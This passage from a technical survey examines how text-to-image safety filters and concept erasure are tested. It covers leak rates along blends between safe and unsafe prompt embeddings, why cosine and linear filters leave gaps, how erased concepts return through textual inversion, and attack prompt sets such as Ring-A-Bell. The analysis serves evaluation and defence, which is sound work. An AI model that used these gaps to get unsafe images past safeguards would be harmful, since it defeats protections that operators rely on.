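The leak interval is the range of weights at which $F(t) = 1$ and $p(t)$ reaches some level $q$, which the testers should fix in advance. A path can have more than one such interval, because a concept may appear and disappear again, as the butterfly did between "butter" and "fly". The leak rate is the average over the $n$ weights tested:

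$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(t_i)\,p(t_i)$$

Suppose a filter blocks everything from $t = 0.6$ upward, and testers try nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9. The noun-pair percentages can stand in for $p(t)$. The five weights that pass contribute 0.15, 0.31, 0.41, 0.71 and 0.95, and the other four contribute nothing, so

$$L = \frac{0.15 + 0.31 + 0.41 + 0.71 + 0.95}{9} = \frac{2.53}{9} \approx 0.28$$

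With $q = 0.5$, the tested weights inside the leak interval are 0.4 and 0.5. Without the filter, the average rate would be 0.72, so the filter removes about 60% of the appearances. Blocking from 0.4 upward would lower the rate to 0.10, but it would also refuse the 29% of pairs at 0.4 for which the noun did not appear.

The 0.28 only illustrates the arithmetic, because the stand-ins are shares of noun pairs for which the noun appeared in at least two of ten pictures, not probabilities for a single picture. It also depends on choices unrelated to the filter. Counting a noun as present if it appears in at least one of the ten pictures gives 0.35, and requiring five gives 0.14. Adding the two endpoints to the tested weights lowers 0.28 to 0.23, if the concept never appears at $t = 0$. Dividing by the five weights that passed the filter, instead of all nine, gives 0.51, which is how often a blend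 that passed shows the concept. A leak rate therefore means little without the list of weights, the detector and the counting rule. It also doesn't predict what users will see, because nobody knows which blends they would make.

The definition needs small changes for other safeguards. An erased model has no filter, so $F(t)$ is 1 for every $t$ and $p(t)$ comes from the erased model itself. The same applies to methods that change the embedding or steer the denoising without refusing anything, such as Safe Latent Diffusion.

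An output checker screens each picture rather than the blend that produced it, so the product in the formula can give the wrong leakage rate. Suppose half the pictures at some weight show a church, the concept being tested, and the checker withholds half of all pictures. Multiplying the share that show a church by the share that pass the checker gives 0.25. But the actual rate is 0 if the checker withholds exactly the church pictures, and 0.5 if it withholds exactly the others. Testers therefore have to count the pictures that both show the concept and reach the user.

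Leakage can also be defined without a filter or an interpolation path. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) defines "residual leakage" as the traces of a concept that remain in an erased model's output distribution, and bounds it by the error of a classifier used to detect them. If the classifier does no better than guessing, leakage in this sense is zero.

### Isn't a blend with an unsafe prompt bound to look unsafe?

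The strongest objection to such a test is that its result is trivial, and this is correct for the image model. A model that follows its input well will produce something churchlike from a blend of a barn prompt and a church prompt. A gallery of unsafe-looking blends is therefore not evidence against a safeguard.

The result becomes informative once the safeguard has had a chance to act. If a filter passed the blend and the picture shows the blocked concept, the filter failed, even if the picture was predictable. For an erased model, the result is informative when the concept does not appear at $t = 1$, where the prompt names it outright, but does appear at a smaller $t$. The erasure then works for the prompt it targets but fails for embeddings between that prompt and the safe one.

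Testers therefore need to know what happens at the endpoint, where erased models differ widely. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, generated 1,500 images from each of several erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts for the erased concept. Two of the erasure methods, UCE and RECE, calculate new cross-attention weights directly instead of retraining the model. Churches still appeared in 85.9% of the images after UCE erased "church", compared with 7.0% after RECE. A church halfway along an interpolation path would be unsurprising on the UCE model, since it usually draws one when given the full prompt. On the RECE model, a rate well above 7% at a lower weight on the church prompt would be worth reporting.

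The golf ball is an even better candidate because it did not appear in any of RECE's 1,500 pictures. The usual rule of thumb (3 divided by the number of samples) puts its rate below about 0.2%. With only ten pictures per blend, as in the noun-pair test, the rate could be as high as 26% even if no golf ball appeared.

The choice of endpoint prompt can also change whether a safeguard appears to work. With explicit prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion produced nudity in 85.5% of Zhu's images, only slightly less than the unaltered model's 88.2%. With the 931 less direct sexual prompts from I2P, it produced nudity in 14.1% of images. Interpolating toward an explicit prompt would mostly show that the safeguard fails at that endpoint.

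Testers also need to run the same blends, with the same starting noise, without the safeguard. If no church appears at a weight of 0.3 on the unfiltered model either, the filter did not cause its absence. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a guardrail from Alibaba, reports this baseline for five current image models. With the guardrail, about 98% of requests ended safely, either with a safe picture or a refusal. Without it, 44 to 57% did, so the guardrail accounts for only around half of the final figure.

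Testers can check the effects of blending itself by interpolating between unrelated prompts, such as the barn and a sailing boat. If the detector flags churches about as often on this path as on the path from the barn to the church, the flags come mostly from detector errors or odd pictures produced by blending, rather than from the church prompt. The same path shows whether a filter refuses blends merely because they are unusual.

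A leak rate measured on harmless stand-ins such as churches may well overstate the rate for the content that operators worry about. *OPSD-Erase* (2026), which presents another erasure method, warns that unsafe concepts are usually rarer in training data than everyday objects and may be easier to suppress. Zhu's figures fit this. UCE left 85.9% of churches but 16.4% of nudity, and RECE left 7.0% of churches and 1.4% of nudity. The comparison is rough because different detectors counted churches and nudity.

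### Failures that resemble leakage

If a filter passes the unsafe prompt itself, it will probably pass most of the path as well. For example, a word list that omits "church" gives $F(t) = 1$ at the church prompt, and that omission is enough to explain whatever appears along the path, without reference to blending. Many of the prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected for I2P would be endpoint misses of this kind for a filter that looks for toxic words.

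At the other end of the path, a safe prompt occasionally produces an unsafe picture by chance. Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens by making one picture with each of the five models for every prompt in RevGen, their set of 10,000 test prompts. Among prompts that did not call for a given type of risk, such as gore, between 0.03% and 3.20% of the pictures showed it anyway. These figures include any false alarms by the language model that labelled the pictures. To count as leakage, the rate of unsafe pictures at a small weight has to exceed this background rate, measured at $t = 0$ on the same model.

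Deliberately crafted prompts are a separate case, because someone has searched for an input that defeats the safeguard. Their success depends heavily on which model the search targeted. Wang and colleagues tested the five current models with two older sets of prompts, both optimized against early image models. Prompts from Ring-A-Bell produced pornographic pictures in 45 to 60% of cases, and those from MMA-Diffusion in 1 to 26%. A path test, by contrast, starts from two ordinary prompts and a list of weights that the testers choose before seeing any pictures. If they try hundreds of pairs and report the worst, they have also searched for a failure, and the result is no longer a rate.

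### Harm from combining permitted concepts

*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines multi-concept compositional unsafety as the case where two concepts $v_1$ and $v_2$ are each safe alone, but the picture that the model makes from both is unsafe. For example, a syringe and white powder are each fine, but a picture with both suggests drug use.

The TwoHamsters benchmark tests pairs of concepts that are safe separately but risky together. It is named after hamsters, which are peaceful alone but fight when housed together. A language model prompted to play people of different ages, faiths and occupations generated candidate pairs, and experts kept 51 pairs. A second language model wrote prompts for each pair and for each concept alone. After filtering, about 20,000 prompts remained, including 5,851 that combine a risky pair and 11,702 single-concept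 controls. The benchmark excludes obfuscated and optimized prompts, so its prompts are ordinary sentences.

An image counts as a failure only if it shows both concepts and the classifier judges it unsafe. This separates models that avoid the harm from models that can't draw what the prompt describes. The table gives the results for five of the 13 models, in per cent.

| Model | Pictures with both concepts | Failures among all pictures | Failures among pictures with both concepts |
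|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 49 | 41 | 85 |
| SDXL | 77 | 72 | 93 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93 | 91 | 97 |
| FLUX.1 | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| GPT-image-2 | 88 | 84 | 96 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 looks much safer than the other models in the third column, mostly because it drew both concepts only half the time. A path test can mislead in the same way, and the run without a safeguard shows whether the model can draw the unsafe content at all.

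FLUX.1's failure rate of nearly 100% is partly due to how Zhang and colleagues chose the prompts. They screened them with FLUX.1 and kept only those for which its images showed the right concepts and passed a check by human annotators. The other models were not used for screening, yet several of them fail almost as often.

The usual safeguards did poorly. The 2022 Stable Diffusion checker caught none of the unsafe combinations, as expected, since its concepts are all sexual. The best single filter, a classifier that reads the prompt, caught 83%, but its published accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged about 35% of the safe examples. Retraining two image classifiers on TwoHamsters raised their detection rates from 21% to 91% and from 25% to 85%, but on pairs missing from the training data they reached only 68% and 70%. Concept erasure on SDXL, tested with ten pairs, at best reduced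 the failure rate among pictures with both concepts from 94% to 85%.

None of this is leakage along a path as defined above, because the prompts are typed, no embeddings are blended, and neither concept is one that a filter should block. But a path test can produce the same effect. At the midpoint of the noun-pair test, most pairs produced some pictures that showed both nouns. If a blend of two permitted things suggests something offensive that neither contains, the harm is compositional even though interpolation produced it. Testing each endpoint alone, as Zhang and colleagues did with their single-concept prompts, shows whether either one was already unsafe.

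### Where a picture becomes unsafe

The leak interval depends on a detector's yes or no answer, but many pictures in the middle of a path don't have a clear one. On a path from a barn to a church, the barn may gain a stubby tower long before it has a steeple with a cross, and people will disagree about when it becomes a church. The same problem can arise with violence, such as on a path from a boxing match to a beating.

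Even single terms fall into this grey zone. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, trained a simple classifier to separate the text embeddings of unsafe terms from those of ordinary harmless ones. It detected 94.5% of unseen unsafe terms and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the harmless ones, but it also flagged 27% of permitted terms that are close to unsafe ones, such as combat sports, historical conflicts and medical emergencies. If a path starts from such a safety-adjacent prompt, a filter may already flag it at $t = 0$, and whether its first images are safe may already be debatable. Starting from a clearly harmless prompt avoids this but makes the test easier.

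Graded labels might help locate where an interpolation path changes from safe to unsafe. RevGen, published in September 2026, rates every prompt from 0 to 5 for pornography and for gore. The pornography grades rise from romantic scenes through swimwear and lingerie to explicit acts. A separate scale for copyrighted characters mostly reflects which character the prompt names.

However, the scale's designers still decide which grades count as risky. Wang and colleagues count a prompt as risky from grade 3 for pornography but from grade 2 for gore. The gore grades also don't consistently rise with severity. Grade 2 covers stabbing and torture without blood, while grade 3 covers a gloomy atmosphere or dangerous objects with no harmful action. A path from a dark barn to a bloody fight could start at grade 3, drop to 1 or 2, and then jump to 4.

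The scale for pictures is coarser, from 0 to 2, and only grade 2 counts as unsafe. Any visible blood is grade 2, but a fight without blood is grade 1, so the boundary between safe and unsafe differs for prompts and pictures. Using the prompt cut-offs, the guardrail's prompt classifier flagged 35 to 47% of the requests whose pictures counted as safe when generated without the guardrail. Some of these prompts were risky and happened to produce a harmless picture, but others asked for content that the image scale grades as safe. This difference alone could cause the weight at which a filter should start blocking along an interpolation path to differ from the weight at which the pictures become unsafe.

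A manual check of about 1,000 pictures found the image labels over 98% accurate. This suggests that the labels follow the rules, but not that the rules draw the line between safe and unsafe in the right place. Testers could use the grades to measure how much the line matters by computing the leak interval twice, once counting grade 1 as unsafe and once counting only grade 2. If the two intervals nearly coincide, the vagueness makes little difference, but if one is much longer, the leak rate mostly reflects the choice of definition. Nobody has yet done this with RevGen because it contains no blended prompts.

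### Tests that come close

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have run a filter along a path from a safe to an unsafe prompt and recorded both the filter's decisions and the resulting pictures. There is therefore no measured rate to compare with the leak rate of 0.28.

The most closely related method is a safeguard from *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024). It assigns an unsafe prompt to one of I2P's seven categories and pairs it with a safe description, such as "full clothing" for sexual prompts. It then runs two denoising processes from the same noise, one for each text, and adds their latents together for some of the steps, with adjustable weights. Changing the weights makes the pictures visibly more or less safe. This creates a path between unsafe and safe, but the method blends latents instead of prompt embeddings, and no filter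 has to classify the points along the path.

Other work provides safe and unsafe endpoints but not the prompts in between. *OVERT* (2025) contains harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, many of them paired with a related unsafe prompt, as a path test would require. *Aegis2.0* (2025) presents a dataset for training safety classifiers and tests its classifier as a prompt filter on 1,860 image prompts of varying difficulty. Its examples progress from safe to moderately unsafe, but they don't form a path because the subject changes from a Mayan temple to an injured person in a park.

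*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) does follow a complete path, but it keeps the prompt fixed and blends the weights of the original model with those of a version that has unlearned a concept. A classifier recognized the concept in nearly 100% of the pictures over most of the range, then the rate dropped abruptly to 0% at a threshold that differed between concepts. If blended prompts behaved the same way, the gradual rise in the noun-pair percentages would mask a sharp boundary for each pair.

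## Why filters on prompts and embeddings leave gaps

Suppose the embeddings of a barn prompt and a church prompt lie 60 degrees apart, and a filter blocks every embedding whose cosine similarity to the church exceeds 0.9. On a spherical path, the blend at weight $t$ is $60(1-t)$ degrees away from the church. A similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 25.8 degrees, so the filter blocks a blend only if

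$$60(1-t) < 25.8, \quad \text{which means} \quad t > 0.57$$

More than half of the path passes the filter. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 widens the blocked region to 36.9 degrees, so blocking starts at about $t = 0.39$. But the filter also blocks every harmless prompt between 25.8 and 36.9 degrees from the church, which might include a town hall with a clock tower.

Straight-line blends give almost the same cut-offs, 0.56 and 0.40. If testers try weights in steps of 0.1, the first filter blocks weights of 0.6 and above, and the second blocks weights of 0.4 and above. With the noun-pair percentages used in place of $p(t)$, those cut-offs gave leak rates of 0.28 and 0.10.

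The weight at which blocking starts also depends on how far apart the two prompts are. When they are 90 degrees apart, the stricter filter, with its threshold of 0.8, lets through every blend up to a weight of 0.59. At 30 degrees, the barn prompt already has a similarity of 0.87 to the church prompt, so the same filter blocks it. The same threshold can therefore start blocking at different weights for different pairs of prompts, and a steeple won't necessarily appear at those weights.

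Filters usually compare a prompt with many forbidden concepts. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) gives the general form, which with cosine similarity becomes: block the prompt $p$ if

$$\max_{p^* \in \mathcal{P}} \cos\big(f(p), f(p^*)\big) > \tau$$

where $f$ is the text encoder, $\mathcal{P}$ the list of unsafe prompts and $\tau$ the threshold. The 2022 Stable Diffusion checker applied much the same rule to finished pictures, as Rando and colleagues worked out. Each entry on the list blocks a cone of directions around itself. More entries close more gaps, but they also take in more harmless prompts. Whether a manageable list can cover unsafe content depends on how the unsafe embeddings are arranged.

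### How unsafe terms are arranged

Some safeguards merge the list of unsafe words into a single object. SAFREE, for example, computes a "toxic subspace" from unsafe words and removes the parts of a prompt's token vectors that lie in that subspace. A subspace of rank $k$ contains every combination of $k$ independent directions, just as a flat sheet of paper has rank 2 in a three-dimensional room.

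Park and colleagues tested whether unsafe meaning fits into such a subspace. They had a language model write 30 terms for each of the seven I2P categories, and the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 turned each term into one vector of 768 numbers. They compared subspaces with an overlap score that is 1 for identical subspaces and averages $k/768$ for random ones.

They began by drawing two separate samples of words from the same category and computing a subspace from each. With five words per sample, the average overlap was 0.34. It rose to 0.56 with ten words and 0.65 with twenty. The "violence" subspace thus depends a good deal on which violent words somebody happened to list. Harmless categories behaved similarly (0.37, 0.62 and 0.73), so this comes from working with short word lists and is not peculiar to unsafe content. (Two separate samples of twenty do not fit into a list of 30,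 so the samples of that size must have overlapped or come from a longer list.)

In this encoder, different unsafe categories, such as hate and self-harm, had little more in common than unrelated harmless categories. Their average overlap was 0.028, compared with 0.021 for the harmless categories and 0.076 for groups of dog breeds. Random subspaces of the same ranks would overlap by about 0.010.

Park and colleagues then left out one category at a time and computed a subspace from the other six. Each subspace captured much less of the omitted category than of the six used to compute it, and the difference remained when they added more directions. A filter built from known kinds of harm is therefore likely to protect less well against other kinds.

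How many directions would cover everything? Park and colleagues estimated this with the effective rank,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\Big)$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the variation among the terms that lies along direction $j$. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, and shares of 90% and 10% give 1.4. A single unsafe category had an effective rank of about 22, and all seven together had 187. They conclude that a subspace would have to remove a great many directions to cover unsafe terms.

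Once the mean is subtracted, 30 terms can span at most 29 directions, and 210 terms at most 209. Both results are fairly close to these limits, so a longer list would probably have given a higher figure. The results show that no small set of directions dominates the listed terms, but 187 is not an estimate of how many directions unsafe content occupies.

Removing many directions also damages permitted prompts. Park and colleagues deleted the unsafe subspace from the embeddings of ordinary words and checked how many of each word's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. Unsafe words changed most, as intended, followed by safety-adjacent words and then other harmless words. The damage grew with the number of deleted directions. The order was the same for T5 and the larger CLIP-type encoder in SDXL.

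This fits the result of their linear classifier, which caught nearly all unsafe terms but also flagged over a quarter of the safety-adjacent ones. The two harmless lists share some entries, such as "doctor" and "nurse", which should make the difference look smaller than it is. The safety-adjacent list also includes "bleeding", "knife" and "explosion", and an operator might well want to review some of these.

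A single subspace or direction misses many kinds of harm if it is small, but if it is large, it distorts harmless concepts such as surgery and boxing along with the harmful ones.

### Correcting a prompt locally

CALM, the safeguard that Park and colleagues propose, tries to avoid this choice by changing different prompts in different ways. It starts from 210 pairs of terms, one unsafe and one harmless, such as "autopsy" and "medical study" or "shooting" and "photography". For each pair it computes the margin

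$$m = \cos(\text{prompt}, \text{unsafe term}) - \cos(\text{prompt}, \text{harmless term})$$

A positive margin means the prompt is closer to the unsafe term. CALM combines the margins in each category into a score and selects up to three categories with a positive score. If no category has a positive score, CALM does not change the prompt.

For each selected category, CALM computes an average direction $q$ from the harmless terms to the unsafe ones. It then changes only tokens that lie too far in this direction, moving them no farther than necessary. For example, in two dimensions, suppose $q$ is (1, 0) and a token is (3, 4), which has length 5. CALM requires a safety margin of 5% of the length, here 0.25, so it moves the token to (−0.25, 4). The second number, which represents everything else the token means, stays the same. A token at (−1, 4) is already far enough on the safe side, so CALM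 does not move it.

Some unsafe content can survive this edit, so CALM also intervenes in the first 30% of the denoising steps. It compares the denoiser's predictions for the unsafe and harmless terms of the selected categories, and subtracts from the guidance whatever points towards the unsafe side. A cap limits the size of this correction.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CALM cut the share of nude pictures from Ring-A-Bell prompts from 80% to 8%. For MMA-Diffusion prompts, it cut the share from 96% to 18%, while SAFREE lowered it only to 60%. Pictures for ordinary captions stayed about as realistic as before (their measured distance from real photographs was 24.7 against 24.5, where lower is better), but each picture took 7.7 seconds instead of 5.5. On 379 I2P prompts covering seven kinds of harm, the average unsafe rate fell from 38% to 16%, as judged by one language model. According to a second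 judge, CALM was about as good as the best rival. CALM did less well on FLUX.1, where 43% of the Ring-A-Bell pictures were still unsafe, compared with 73% without it.

A smaller test supports the local approach more directly. On random samples of 30 prompts, deleting one pooled subspace left 46% of the pictures unsafe, compared with 7% for the full method. The comparison is not quite even, because the full method also corrects the denoising.

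CALM still has to classify each blend as safe or unsafe. If barn and church were its only pair, the margin would be zero halfway between them and CALM would leave every blend below $t = 0.5$ unchanged, but in the noun-pair count, most concepts already appeared at a weight of 0.4. CALM actually combines 30 pairs per category, so it could start changing blends at a lower or higher $t$. Park and colleagues did not test blends.

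### Is a straight boundary enough?

The simplest filter after a similarity threshold is a linear classifier, which divides the embedding space with a flat boundary. It computes a weighted sum of the embedding's values, using fixed weights, and classifies the embedding as safe or unsafe by the sign of the result. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) uses a basic version of this rule to retrain an image model. It subtracts the average embedding of unsafe descriptions from that of safe ones, and treats a training prompt as unsafe if its embedding has a negative cosine similarity to the resulting direction.

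Along a straight path, such a score changes at a constant rate. If the barn scores 0.2 and the church −0.1, the blend scores $0.2(1-t) - 0.1t$ before any rescaling, which reaches zero at $t = 0.67$. Rescaling the blend does not change the score's sign, so the blend switches from safe to unsafe exactly once, at a point that depends only on the two endpoint scores.

If a linear filter on embeddings passes two prompts, it also passes every blend between them. It therefore cannot catch a forbidden concept that appears between two permitted prompts, as the butterfly appeared between "butter" and "fly". A curved boundary could in principle catch it, as could a similarity threshold around the forbidden concept. The shape of the boundary therefore matters in practice, and recent papers disagree about it.

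Tan, Wang and Wang (2026) write in *DTVI* that safe and unsafe meanings are strongly linearly separable in CLIP's embedding space. They cite the 2021 paper that introduced CLIP for this claim and did not measure it themselves. Their safeguard trains linear classifiers to distinguish the unsafe categories from one another, and uses the classifiers to get one direction per category. It removes a prompt embedding's components along those directions, then shifts the embedding away from the average difference between unsafe and safe prompts. A second stage similarly weakens unsafe features inside the denoiser.

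DTVI cut the number of unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 by an average of 94% across four sets of sexual prompts, and by 89% across the seven I2P categories. On three of the sexual sets, editing only the text embedding cut unsafe pictures by 54%, correcting only the denoiser cut them by 78%, and doing both cut them by 93%. The text edit may have had less effect because the shape of the boundary between safe and unsafe meaning makes linear directions miss much of the unsafe side, but it may equally be because DTVI limits the edit to 10% of the embedding's size. In a separate test of the full method, loosening this limit removed more unsafe pictures but also changed ordinary ones more.

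DTVI edits every prompt, so it changes harmless pictures too. The distance between ordinary pictures made with and without the safeguard was 20.5 for DTVI and 4.4 for SafeRedir, which intervenes only on prompts it classifies as unsafe. Tan and colleagues accept the larger change because a selective method gives no protection when its detector misses an unsafe prompt.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering*, argue that straight directions are not enough. They work with activations, the intermediate numbers inside a model's layers. For training they built SafeSteerDataset, 2,300 pairs of closely matched safe and unsafe prompts in 23 subcategories. In one pair, the safe prompt describes someone growing lettuce in a kitchen with a hydroponic system, and the unsafe one describes a hidden room for growing marijuana. A language model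 wrote the pairs, and each had to reach a cosine similarity above 0.7 in a separate embedding model. (The count was 2,300 before this check as well as after it, so it apparently removed nothing.)

A threshold filter would have little room to separate safe from unsafe prompts in this dataset, because every pair has a similarity above 0.7, which means an angle of less than 45.6 degrees. In this embedding space, a filter that blocked everything above 0.7 would block the lettuce prompt along with the marijuana prompt. A threshold of 0.9 would let the lettuce prompt through, but also up to 43% of a spherical path between two prompts 45.6 degrees apart.

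The method (CAT) trains a small neural network to move the activations of an unsafe prompt to those of its safe partner. A penalty discourages changes to activations that are already safe. An optional gate applies the correction only when the activations resemble those of unsafe prompts.

The case for a curved map starts with four toy datasets in two dimensions. When the safe and unsafe points form two round clouds, shifting all the points by the same amount works as well as a neural network. In the other three, the network succeeded and two simple linear methods failed:

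- **Ovals.** A horizontal oval has to become a vertical one with the same centre. The average difference is zero, so a shift does nothing.
- **Crescent.** A crescent has to become a round cloud.
- **Four clusters.** Two diagonally opposite clusters have to move towards the centre, and the other two away from it.

The ovals and the clusters do not actually need a curved map. A quarter turn is linear, so a general linear map can turn one oval into the other. If the four clusters sit symmetrically around the centre, the matrix

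$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

sends (1, 1) outward to (1.5, 1.5) and (−1, 1) inward to (−0.5, 0.5). The two methods in the comparison failed because one can only shift points and the other can only stretch each axis separately. The crescent is a better example, but whether real unsafe activations look like a crescent is an empirical matter.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tested the method on two image models: Z-Image, a diffusion model, and Infinity, which builds pictures from tokens one scale at a time. The table shows the percentage of unsafe pictures. The score in brackets measures how well pictures match ordinary prompts, and higher is better. Each entry uses the best setting they found. The simple shift moves activations by the average difference between safe and unsafe prompts.

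| Model | No correction | Simple shift | Curved map, no penalty | Curved map with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | 33.9 (0.35) | 9.6 (0.34) | 9.1 (0.34) | 7.0 (0.33) |
| Infinity | 31.7 (0.33) | 12.2 (0.32) | 11.3 (0.25) | 4.8 (0.32) |

The curved map is clearly better on Infinity. The Z-Image percentages are consistent with a test set of 230 prompts, in which case the difference between 9.6% and 7.0% is six pictures. The penalty seems to matter more than the curve. Without the penalty, the curved map did about as well as the simple shift on Z-Image and damaged ordinary pictures on Infinity. A general linear map did badly on both models, but Chrabąszcz and colleagues did not report results for one trained with the penalty, which would have been the fairest comparison.

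They repeated the test with sexual content only, where a shift in one direction might have been enough, and concluded that even a single category has a complex boundary. On Z-Image, however, 7.3% of the pictures remained unsafe after the simple shift and 4.7% after the curved map, a difference of three pictures versus two with about 41 test prompts. On Infinity, the curved map reduced the unsafe rate from 19.5% to 9.8%, but the match with ordinary prompts also fell, from 0.32 to 0.22.

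Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, used 1,000 pairs from the same dataset and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They computed the average difference between safe and unsafe prompts inside a language model such as Llama 3.1 and translated this direction into the text encoders of four image generators. They fitted the translation using only harmless texts, then added the translated direction to every token vector of a prompt.

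On the distilled version of FLUX.1, 31% of pictures generated from I2P prompts were unsafe. A standard linear translation lowered that share to 11%, a direction computed from unsafe prompts in FLUX.1's own encoder lowered it to 8.5%, and a random direction lowered it only to 28%. But on Z-Image-Turbo, a random direction alone lowered the rate from 30% to 17% and made pictures match their prompts less well, so part of any improvement on that model may come from general damage to its output.

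Poppi and colleagues suggest that the safety structure shared between models is largely linear, because translating the direction with a small neural network worked no better than translating it with a linear map. This result is about translation and doesn't show that the boundary between safe and unsafe prompts is flat. Their results also favour using more than one direction. When the method had a separate direction for each category and was given each prompt's category, it removed more unsafe content for a similar match with the prompts. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, likewise found that what remained after data filtering was not carried by a removable encoder direction.

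The papers disagree less than their wording suggests, because they measured different things. DTVI, CAT and Poppi and colleagues all count unsafe pictures after shifting a prompt or its activations somewhere safer. A shift can succeed without closely following the boundary between safe and unsafe content, provided it is large enough and leaves ordinary pictures intact. Park and colleagues fitted a boundary and counted its errors. A flat boundary separated clearly unsafe terms from clearly harmless ones well but did poorly on the terms in between. They did not try a curved boundary on the same terms, so it remains unclear whether one would fix those errors or whether safe and unsafe meanings overlap in the encoder.

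### Direction and length

Because cosine similarity ignores length, a cosine filter would have a serious weakness if an embedding's length determined whether a picture was unsafe.

In *SafeText*, Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025) tested this with prompts for sexual pictures. They either rotated a prompt's embedding without changing its length or lengthened it without changing its direction, moving it the same distance in both cases. They generated pictures from the same noise before and after each change and counted exposed body parts with NudeNet, an automatic nudity detector. At a distance of 20, rotation removed 99.3% of the exposed body parts and lengthening removed 35.7%.

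Direction therefore matters much more than length, which supports using cosine similarity. But the rotation did not necessarily remove the unsafe part of the prompt specifically. In the same test with safe prompts, rotating and lengthening the embeddings both changed the pictures a lot, so a large rotation may remove nudity simply because the picture no longer follows the prompt. Hu and colleagues also did not test shorter embeddings, and straight-line blends are shorter than their endpoints. A cosine filter gives the shortened midpoint the same score as the full-length midpoint of a spherical path.

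They used the result to design a safeguard that retrains the text encoder and leaves the denoiser alone. Training minimizes

$$L_u - \lambda L_e$$

where $L_u$ is the average distance that safe prompts move from their old embeddings, and $L_e$ rewards unsafe prompts for turning away from theirs, ideally to a right angle. The factor $\lambda$ sets the balance. Safe prompts have to keep both direction and length, but for unsafe prompts only direction counts. With 30,000 prompts of each kind, the retrained encoder removed at least 98.7% of exposed body parts on four sets of ordinary unsafe prompts. It also changed pictures for safe prompts less than half as much as the best of six other methods did.

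Once the encoder is retrained, the interpolation path ends at the new church embedding, which should no longer produce a church. The denoiser is unchanged and can still draw churches, so blends with the old embedding might still produce them. The 98.7% therefore applies to prompts that go through the new encoder, not to every embedding the denoiser accepts.

### When the filter and the generator disagree about a prompt

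A filter can also fail because it represents the prompt differently from the image generator, so it may not recognize a concept that the generator still draws. *Mind the Gap* (2026) calls this the filter-generator discrepancy.

A text filter typically learns from examples that people have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable, whereas the denoiser learns which pictures go with which captions. "Notre-Dame at dusk" contains no word for a religious building, so a simple filter meant to block churches may pass it, but the denoiser was trained on many photographs of the cathedral.

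The filter and the denoiser may also receive different information. Park and colleagues' classifier works on one vector per term, but the denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives 77 vectors. Tan and colleagues edit all 77 because the text encoder spreads unsafe meaning over the whole sequence. The mismatch could be larger in FLUX.1, where a CLIP-based filter would check only the summary of the prompt and miss what T5's token vectors contribute.

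*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available measure of how much a filter can lose by examining only the prompt. Its detector uses the denoiser's activations. After steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, it takes the difference between the activations with and without the prompt, both of which guidance already computes. It summarizes these differences as averages and typical sizes, which a linear classifier turns into a risk score. If the score is too high, the system stops before finishing the picture.

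The researchers compared the new detector with three that examine only the prompt or its embedding. They tested five generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to Z-Image, on six sets of nudity prompts and two of violence prompts. Each detector's threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of 300 harmless prompts. The three prompt and embedding detectors caught 25% to 43% of the unsafe inputs on average, and the new detector caught 92% to 96%.

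The comparison favours the new detector in two ways. Several test sets contain prompts optimized to get past safeguards, which puts prompt detectors at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues also trained a separate detector for every generator and every type of harm. But the gap was just as wide for the nudity prompts from I2P, which came from real users. On those, the prompt detectors caught 11 to 55%, while the new detector caught at least 95%.

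These are shares of unsafe inputs, not all of which would have produced an unsafe picture. Li and colleagues count an input as unsafe whether or not it produces one, so a miss rate of 5% can't be converted directly into a leak rate.

Li and colleagues' detector is linear, so a flat boundary can work well for one type of harm in one generator if it is applied to the right values, in this case the denoiser's activations. These activations need not change along a straight line when the embedding does, so the detector avoids the limitation of a linear filter on embeddings and could in principle flag a forbidden concept between two permitted prompts. It was trained and tested only on typed prompts, and how it would score embeddings between them is unknown.

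## Why erased concepts can return

Most erased models can still draw the concept they were edited to remove. If they could not, erasure should in principle handle blended prompts better than a filter, because no embedding, typed or blended, would produce the concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) tested seven erasure methods on 13 harmless concepts, including churches, golf balls and the style of Van Gogh. With one of the methods, UCE, the concept appeared in 4.4% of pictures when the prompt named it, but in 71.2% after textual inversion, which searches for an input that makes the model reproduce given pictures. The unedited model's rate was about 78%, so UCE seems mainly to have cut the link between the word and the pictures.

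### Redirecting a concept to an anchor

Most erasure methods train the denoiser to respond to the target concept as if the prompt had named something else, the anchor. For "church", the anchor could be another building, "a photo" or an empty prompt. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\theta$ for the edited ones, the usual objective is to minimize

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z, c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z, c_a) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z, c_r) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z, c_r) \rVert^2$$

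Here $c_e$ is the embedding of the prompt to erase, $c_a$ is the embedding of the anchor, and $c_r$ is the embedding of a prompt whose images should stay the same. The first term suppresses the target concept, the second preserves other concepts, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

ESD, the method introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, pushes the model away from the target. As Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, write it, the edited model's prediction for the erased prompt should equal

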